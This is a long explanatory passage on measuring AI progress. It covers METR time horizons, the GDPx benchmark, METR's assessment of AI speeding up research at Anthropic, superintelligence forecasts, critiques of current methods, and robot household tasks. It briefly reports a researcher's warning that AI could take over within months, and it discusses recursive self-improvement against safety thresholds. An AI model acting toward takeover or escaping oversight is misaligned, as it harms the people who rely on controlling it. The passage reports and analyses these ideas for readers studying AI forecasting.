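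A bigger problem is that the two figures count different people's hours. METR's times come from capable people who are new to the project, and Naam accepts that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A benchmark task of 160 minutes and an OpenAI task of 16 minutes could therefore involve much the same work. Witkin points to another source of inflation in METR's times. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

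Dividing Naam's ratios by ten leaves gaps of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. Dividing instead by the 5-to-18-fold difference between METR's code maintainers and outside contractors would leave a gap of 1.8 to 6.6 at OpenAI. Both adjustments assume that OpenAI's estimates refer to someone who already knows the work. If the estimates refer to a newcomer, neither adjustment applies and Naam's full gap remains.

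His benchmark figures are also extrapolations. Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon, three to four hours, is only 12 to 15 times as long as 16 minutes. This comparison makes the benchmark look somewhat better than it should, because METR tested Mythos Preview in March and OpenAI's October agents were newer. A comparison at 50% success gives a similar result. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish METR tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, it is 18 times the October figure of 2 hours 13 minutes, which is at the top of the range that expertise might explain.

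Naam is therefore right that an hour of work on a benchmark is not equivalent to an hour of work in an office. His case for calling the charts wrong is weaker, because much of the gap may come from comparing the time newcomers take with the time specialists take.

Even his full gap, a factor of 33, might only be a delay, since it amounts to about five doublings. If real-work ability keeps doubling every five months, OpenAI's agents would reach the level that the benchmark implies for today in about two years. At the pace in the 80% row, they would need about eight years, which is nearly the whole of the near term. Reliable work among people depends on high success rates, for which the data are poorest.

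A task's length is also a crude guide to whether a model can do it. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-5.2, which succeeded in only 25% of attempts at a three-minute task (finding the tallest building) but in every attempt at a six-hour task (classifying recordings of macaques). Tasks that it almost never completed were nearly as common as tasks with success rates between 10% and 90%. A company can respond by giving the model only the jobs it does well, but a home-care agent has much less choice because it has to deal with whatever happens that day.

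### Tests of judgment

OpenAI's figures provide little evidence about judgment, because its researchers mostly do that work themselves. METR tested judgment more directly in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

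Zero is a striking result, but its meaning depends on how many designs by human applicants the same researchers would have found useful, which may not be many. In the philosophy task, no software can establish how good an argument is, so the standard presumably comes from human opinion, and a model that disagreed with the graders for good reasons would lose marks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and said that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

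An earlier METR experiment avoids the marking problem by using open-ended work with an exact score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They may change almost anything about the training method, and the score is the training time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR started six models from an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

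The speedrun's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the models' ideas, though many were unoriginal. Human contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The modest gains suggest that quick, automatic feedback isn't enough when the hard part is thinking of something worth trying. The gains may also have been modest because the models started late, after volunteers had already made the easier improvements and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

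### Hard professional tasks

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a test of much broader professional work, on which the best model scored 12%. The test covers 11 fields: chip design, hardware design, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, law, quantitative trading, software engineering, alignment and recursive self-improvement. The research firm SemiAnalysis built it with 14 specialist data companies.

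GDPx is better suited to comparing models and tracking their progress than to estimating how much of a lawyer's work they could take over. A score of 12% does not mean that AI can do 12% of professional work. The firm chose fields where it expects advanced AI to earn the most money and deliberately left out others, including government and insurance. It also wanted tasks that the best models would usually fail, which lowers the scores. Its discussion of how to write such tasks uses a success rate below 20% as an example.

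Safety filters lower some of the scores further. AI companies run classifiers that block requests that look dangerous, and these sometimes stop Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from completing tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore also rank the models without those three fields. The best available model for cybersecurity was Muse Wonder Full, which is not among the overall leaders. The filters make the scores harder to use for judging safety, because a model can score low either because it lacks a dangerous skill or because a filter blocks that skill.

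Abilities were uneven in the unfiltered fields as well. Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, while GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and recursive self-improvement. In finance and law, nearly every model scored zero. That would fit the idea that training lags where feedback is slow or unclear, but faulty tasks could also explain the zeros.

Kan and colleagues say that many popular benchmarks contain unfair tasks, and that writing hard but fair ones takes expertise in the subject. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. If all of those tasks rejected correct work, a perfect programmer would score about 70%. Broken tasks can therefore make scores on open-ended work understate ability, though scores on neat, self-contained problems can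 overstate it.

### How fast these scores are rising

Low scores on new tests have not stayed low for long. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months. Results on the speedrun have also improved somewhat, from a lower base. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, but newer models from the same two companies made small, real improvements.

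In OpenAI's task data, the odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose 2.9-fold between March and October. As a rough projection, if the odds kept rising at that rate, agents would complete about 71% of such tasks by May 2027 and 99% by the middle of 2029. The odds on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose faster, 3.6-fold, and at that rate agents would reach 99% on those a few months earlier. It makes little sense for agents to master the longer tasks first, so at least one of these trends cannot last.

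GDPx and METR's new judgment tasks have only their first results, so there is no comparable trend for them yet. The case for rapid progress is therefore good for delegated tasks with a known outcome, but mostly untested for judgment. One OpenAI researcher, quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, still considers himself better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but is not at all sure this will last long.

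## How soon could general superintelligence be built?

The trends in benchmarks and time horizons come from years when people did most AI research. Anyone who extends them into the 2030s assumes research will continue at roughly the same pace. The main argument for an early superintelligence is that research will speed up because AI systems will do more and more of it.

### From Good to current models

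In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good argued that this machine could design better machines than people can, and that those machines could design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

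The modern version of the argument starts earlier, because a system can speed up AI research without beating people at everything, as long as it is useful to the people who do the research. It does not have to rewrite itself either. Engineers use today's model to write code and run experiments, so they finish the next model sooner, and that model helps them more. This is recursive self-improvement in a broad sense. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its successor without human involvement.

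Good's argument does not account for improvements becoming harder to find. Earlier designers have already made the easy ones, so a better designer also faces a harder problem. Progress speeds up only if the designers' ability grows faster than the difficulty.

### A simple model of the loop

Suppose that every doubling of the total research done so far yields r doublings of software capability, meaning what a company can get out of a fixed amount of hardware. The total must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double capability once, so each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

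Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that they work twice as fast after each doubling. The time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is then:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last if r is 1.25, and about 19% more if r is 0.8. The table shows how far these cases diverge over ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, using an invented figure of six months for the first doubling.

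| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 13% less | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 19% more | 29 months | 12.3 years |

Taken literally, the top row implies infinitely many doublings in less than four years. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall as software approaches the limits of its hardware. In the bottom row, progress never stops, but the loop alone cannot keep it from slowing.

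The model leaves out experiments. Researchers test ideas by training AI models, which takes computer chips as well as thought. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI labour speeds up research by a factor of only the square root of two. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r at 1.25, that is 23% longer instead of 13% shorter. The loop would accelerate only if r were above 2.

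Assuming a fixed number of chips is pessimistic, since AI companies keep buying more. Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, though not necessarily more at the scale of the largest models. If the computing power available for experiments doubled whenever capability did, the original formula would apply again. Whether the loop sustains itself therefore depends on both the supply of chips and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues also address this question in a paper. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months.

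### METR's study inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys and counts of code written, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

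METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, but some disagreement remained.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That is about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

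That interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of analysis method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for that drop. The scores of Anthropic's early models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

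In the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it also includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in the speed of progress, but calls this figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

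AI mostly helped Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them, though METR saw signs that AI's fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR found no major bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development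 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the 80% figure still rests almost entirely on METR's judgment.

METR's access revealed a discrepancy that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It told readers that the public report understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

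The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, meeting it requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research to be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

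### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra, who did not work on her colleagues' study, argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling each researcher's output. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, assuming it supplied half of past progress, or two and a half times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

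Software research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that labour would have to increase about tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day.

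Anthropic's staff give a similar figure. In October, users of its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But these estimates came from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points to an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them.

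Counts of code are harder to exaggerate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried. He assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

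Kwa's lower limit is far below the staff's figure of 12 times. Cotra's arithmetic, worked backwards, implies that doubling researchers' output would speed up overall progress by only 1.2 to 1.3 times. If AI has doubled their output, it would explain about a quarter of the acceleration that METR found. It can explain most of the acceleration only if researchers have become several times more productive, and nobody has published a careful measurement of that.

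### Other explanations for the acceleration

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different cause in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noting that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. The company introduced reasoning models at that time, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models sped up only once, in late 2025, and by about the same amount, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

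This explanation would also account for the lower industry-wide figure of 1.4, since the other companies' gains would already be in the earlier data. It fits with Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic similarly said the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview came from human research and not from AI.

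The data might also show a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph in several ways and read it as a large step up with the Mythos models followed by a moderate acceleration. In one version, progress after Mythos runs at 1.63 times its earlier rate. With so few models on the graph, it is hard to tell a jump from a change of slope.

The economists Imas and Garicano reply to METR that higher spending explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute does not settle this, because money also buys staff, data and computing power for experiments. METR saw figures for headcount and several kinds of compute and may have allowed for them, but the redactions prevent anyone else from checking. Spending and AI also overlap as causes, because a company that speeds up its progress by running thousands of agents has to pay a great deal for them.

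All these alternatives explain late 2025 better than October 2026, and METR accepts that other causes were important at the start. The alternatives are harder to dismiss for the industry as a whole. METR's time horizons, which cover models from several companies, show no general acceleration this year. The doubling time was somewhat longer in the November update than in the January one, though METR changed its tasks in between.

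Anthropic has therefore probably sped up, and AI is probably one reason, but the evidence for a self-sustaining loop is much weaker. A single improvement in training would raise the pace once, while a loop with a high enough r would keep raising it. If Anthropic stayed at twice its old pace, it would make six years' worth of progress at the old rate from 2027 through 2029. If its pace instead doubled every year, it would make 4 + 8 + 16, or 28 years' worth. One more year of data would make these cases much easier to distinguish.

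### What the forecasts are forecasts of

METR's study led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. The AI Futures Project, which produced the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, issued an update in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, all the project's forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that can take over AI research, will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously said his median estimate was about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a system able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

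Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, went further in talks and an interview the same month. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress and could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is a warning about a possible outcome, not a median date for a defined machine, so it can't be compared directly with the other forecasts. Cotra's article has the subtitle "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", but that extrapolation depends on the acceleration continuing to compound. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the expected course of events.

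Larger groups have given much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked about AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median forecast was 2050, and that of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, was 2047.

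Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has two questions about when general AI will be developed. The easier one, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass tests of conversation, language, school mathematics and a video game. The harder one requires a single system to pass more demanding tests and to assemble a model car from instructions, given suitable robot hands. In July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

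*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

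| Forecaster | Made in | What would have to exist | Includes physical work? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | No | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | AI that passes a short list of tests | No | August 2028 |
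| Metaculus | July 2026 | AI that passes harder tests and builds a model car | Yes | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Yes | 50% by 2047 |
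| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | Yes | 50% by 2116 |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. The two AI Impacts answers, one about tasks and one about occupations, are 69 years apart, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. A researcher who can imagine a machine doing each of a nurse's tasks may still find it hard to imagine one doing the whole job.

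For a system that is to operate among people, the most important difference between the definitions is whether they include physical work. A machine that could automate every office job but not change a bed would meet the AI Futures Project's definition and fail the one in the AI Impacts survey. Adding a modest physical test, along with harder written ones, moves the Metaculus date by four years. Much of the gap between 2027 and the middle of the century would disappear if all the forecasts used the same definition. The remaining delay would depend partly on how fast companies could develop and build robots.

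The remaining differences between forecasts reflect real disagreement. The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute both ask when AI will outperform very skilled people at non-physical work, but their dates are about 20 years apart. Timing explains some of this gap, because the institute finished its survey months before METR published its study. The main dispute is about whether AI research speeds itself up. People who expect a runaway feedback loop think the first system able to do AI research will soon lead to systems that can do everything else, while those who don't expect one think AI will master professions one at a time.

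None of the machines in the table is clearly a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, though AI that can automate white-collar work would come closest. A date for any of them is therefore at best an early estimate for superintelligence, unless the loop would produce superintelligence soon afterward.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Predictions of human-level and superintelligent AI have usually been too early. In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That same year, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Bostrom was more cautious. In 1998 he argued that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of this century, which ends around 2033, so his prediction could still prove correct.

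By contrast, predictions of measured progress have recently been too low. A new model half fulfilled Cotra's January guess about time horizons within weeks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 article, included a scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of the year, but the November figure was 3.6 months. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* took METR's original results as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, but the trend has since steepened. Lifland calculates that, if METR's estimates are right, AI's speedup of research is now about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

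Expert forecasts have moved the same way. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier. A median that shifts that far in a year is a poor guide to the actual date, so the difference between a forecast of 2047 and one of 2050 means little.

These two patterns are compatible. Recent forecasters have underestimated how quickly systems would improve on tests, while earlier ones overestimated how soon success on hard intellectual tasks would lead to general ability. *AI 2027* has been right about the tests so far. Its forecast for 2027 also depends on AI progressing from doing well-specified research tasks to choosing which research is worth doing, and the evidence that it can make that judgment is still weak. On this record, superintelligence before 2030 is a serious possibility, but it requires a stronger loop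 than anyone has yet shown. A weaker loop would be enough by 2035, because even at the current pace, AI would by then have made as much progress as it would in many more years at the old rate.

### The case against present methods

All these forecasts assume that the present approach to AI, or something it helps researchers find, can reach general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (quoted in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026).

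One of his arguments is mathematical. If each piece of text a language model produces has a small chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n pieces has a (1 − e)^n chance of being right. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 pieces is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 pieces is almost never right. The argument implies that language models should almost always fail at longer work.

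The results of 2026 have badly weakened this argument. Agents now complete software tasks that take people many hours, and they produce far more than 10,000 pieces of text in doing so. The formula fails because it treats errors as permanent. An agent can run its program and fix whatever makes it crash, and training rewards it for doing so. The Riemann proof, with its 17 million checked lines, is an extreme case.

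LeCun's other main argument has held up better. He argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions. People learn such a model mostly by looking and touching. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while AI systems have needed far more practice. AI results in mathematics and software are not evidence either way, because neither field requires predicting how physical objects behave. Current systems train on images and video as well as text, so LeCun could be right about models trained only on text and still be wrong about the systems that companies will build next.

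Marcus objects instead that neural networks are unreliable, especially in situations unlike their training. They now fail less often, but the problem remains, and the length of task that OpenAI's agents could finish 80% of the time has barely changed. His doubts bear more on whether a superintelligence could be trusted around people than on whether anyone can build one. Unreliable systems may still speed up AI research if somebody checks their work, long before they are fit to look after a child.

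Many AI researchers shared these doubts until recently. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had only 475 respondents, and it records opinion from before the gains of 2026. Its question was also ambiguous. Someone who thought that larger language models would not be enough, but that adding reinforcement learning might be, could have answered either way.

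Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much more sweeping claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that no computer can ever have general intelligence, whatever the method. Their reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, made up of the brain and the body it belongs to.
2. Complex systems of this kind keep changing the way they behave, depend heavily on context and never settle into a fixed set of possible states.
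3. Mathematics can describe such systems in part, but cannot produce a model accurate enough to reproduce their behaviour. Learning from data does not help, because past data do not represent what the system will do next.
4. A computer can only run mathematical models, so it cannot reproduce human intelligence.

The second and third steps are persuasive. Nobody can predict next year's weather day by day, and a person is harder to predict than the weather. The argument also applies to neural networks, which are mathematical models fitted to data, so it does not depend on the weaknesses of any particular product.

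The fourth step is the weakest. A machine can match what a mind achieves without reproducing the mind, just as an aeroplane can fly without reproducing a bird. A weather model that cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next year can still generate realistic weather. Similarly, a language model can hold a sensible conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that some achievements, such as dealing with a stranger's grief, require the full human system. That may be true, but it has to be shown for each achievement, because computers keep doing things that were supposed to be beyond them.

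Open-ended conversation was among their leading examples of what machines could not master, but current systems have made that claim much harder to defend. Research mathematics has also become a poor example of a limit on machines. No number of successes can disprove the general claim, though, because its defenders can always say that the decisive ability is still missing. A weaker version of their point about changing systems also still holds. Households and workplaces keep changing in ways that past data do not cover, so a machine that is superhuman on every existing test could still meet situations there that its training did little to prepare it for.

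## How well do robots do ordinary physical work?

Past data never fully cover jobs like changing a bed, because a crumpled sheet rarely lies the same way twice. Robots can now do some of these jobs, but they are usually slow and often fail. Many of the most impressive demonstrations depend on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely.

The research institute Epoch AI assesses robots by how often they succeed, how fast they are compared with a person, what they cost, and how well their skills transfer to new places and objects. A single video of a robot folding a shirt establishes almost none of these. Epoch AI counts only robots that act autonomously, which excludes the large majority of industrial robots because they follow scripts or a remote operator.

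### How a robot learns a chore

Newer general-purpose robots run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. After each brief movement, the model uses new camera images to calculate what the robot should do next.

Robot developers usually start with a model that already handles pictures and text. One such developer, Physical Intelligence, then trains the model on a mixture of robot movements, captioned images and scenes labelled with the next step of a task. The pictures and text can teach a model what a sock looks like and in what order to make a bed, but they contain very little about how to hold a sock.

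That knowledge comes mostly from teleoperated demonstrations. The roboticist Benjie Holson, formerly at Google X and now at OpenAI, describes the usual method in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. An operator moves one robot by hand while an identical one copies it, or steers the robot with a virtual-reality headset and controllers. The team records hundreds of demonstrations of an activity that lasts 10 to 30 seconds, then trains the network to imitate them.

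A robot that only imitates its operator can do no better than the operator. In September 2025, Holson wrote that operators generally could not feel the forces at the robot's wrists, had no sense of touch and could do little with the fingers except open and close them. He guessed from videos that precision was about one to three centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel, which partly explains why so many companies film their robots doing laundry.

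With practice, a robot can do better than the demonstrations it learned from. Developers use reinforcement learning for this, as they do with language models. Physical Intelligence used it in November 2025 to raise the success rate and speed of its π*0.6 model on real tasks. But practice with a physical robot is slow, because each attempt happens in real time and someone has to reset the objects afterward. A simulation can run enormous numbers of attempts in seconds.

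### Why running came first

Simulation works best for movements of the robot's own body. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026). The previous year's winner took more than 20 seconds.

Engineers know a robot's weight, dimensions and motor strength, and a running track is flat and hard, so a simulated sprint can closely match a real one. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". Figure, a Californian robot maker, claims in *Introducing Helix 02* that one neural network for stable, natural movement has replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

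The robot sprinters in Beijing had trouble stopping and slammed into a thick mat a few metres past the finish, according to The Straits Times' *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* Hindustan Times reports that Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the wider weakness the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot performs a practised routine superbly until something unexpected, such as a kerb or a small child, interrupts it. Developers can add random obstacles to the simulation, but only kinds they have thought of.

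Simulating manipulation, the handling of objects, requires getting far more details right. Holson points out that a wooden block lies on one of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways. Lifting one corner of a T-shirt moves the rest of it. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each need a different grip. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, a robot can learn a grip that drops a real wet plate.

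People correct such errors by feel. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says that robot hands can be extremely dexterous but cannot match the sensitivity of human hands, which can find a single grain of sand. Figure claims that touch sensors and cameras in its newest robot's palms let it pick out individual pills and dispense precise amounts from a syringe. Developers are also building world models, which learn to generate interactive videos for robots to practise in. These capture more of the mess of a real room than hand-built simulations do, but they perform poorly in situations missing from their training data.

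In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, quoted in the blog post *Moravecs Paradox*, Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to give a computer adult-level performance on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Mobility has since become much easier, at least on flat ground, so the paradox now applies mainly to handling objects.

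Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) offers two explanations for why physical tasks that people find easy are hard for robots. First, our ancestors handled objects every day but had little use for skills like calculus, so we evolved to be very good at handling objects and tend to underestimate how hard it is. Second, people don't post instructions online for how to move an arm to scrub a pan, because they already know how and can't put it into words.

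According to the second explanation, the paradox results largely from a shortage of data, which money can fix. Physical Intelligence has a stake in that view, but it also has some evidence for it from a contest that Holson devised.

### The Humanoid Olympics

Holson thought sports and kickboxing revealed little about what people want from robots. In September 2025 he announced the Humanoid Olympics, a set of 15 household tasks with a medal for the first robot to do each one. An eight-year-old could easily do most of them. Entrants had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

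Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that it had done ten of them, shown here in bold.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | **Self-closing pull door** |
| Laundry | **Fold an inside-out T-shirt** | **Turn a sock inside out** | Hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | **Clean a window** | **Make a peanut butter sandwich** | **Use a key** |
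| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | **Use a dog-waste bag** | Peel an orange by hand |
| Wet work | **Wipe a counter** | **Wash peanut butter off the gripper** | **Wash a greasy pan** |

The company's robot also peeled an orange, but it used a tool, which broke the rules, so the company did not count the attempt. The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. For the key task, the robot picked the keys up from a table, but Holson had wanted them dropped into its grip, and he still lists that version as unclaimed.

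These are the company's own results, though an outsider chose the tasks. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Understanding AI reports that the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

Physical Intelligence trained its model separately for each task, with under nine hours of data for most. For the sock task, it used 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data. If the recordings contain little besides those demonstrations, the robot took nearly three minutes per sock even with a person steering it.

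The company also trained a model that understood images and text but had not learned from its earlier robot data. This model completed none of the tasks and on average got 9% of the way through them, so earlier experience with other physical tasks made a very large difference. The result measures how easily a company can teach a robot a particular chore, and is much weaker evidence of how the robots would do in someone else's kitchen.

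Holson's rules also reward a single success, even if the robot is unreliable. A robot that fails nine times out of ten can win a medal if its owners film enough attempts, which would be ten on average. Physical Intelligence was open about its failures and said it had not done everything it could to raise the success rate.

In January 2026, Holson wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that robots had completed nearly all of the first set of tasks about 15 months sooner than he expected, and he introduced a second set of 15 tasks.

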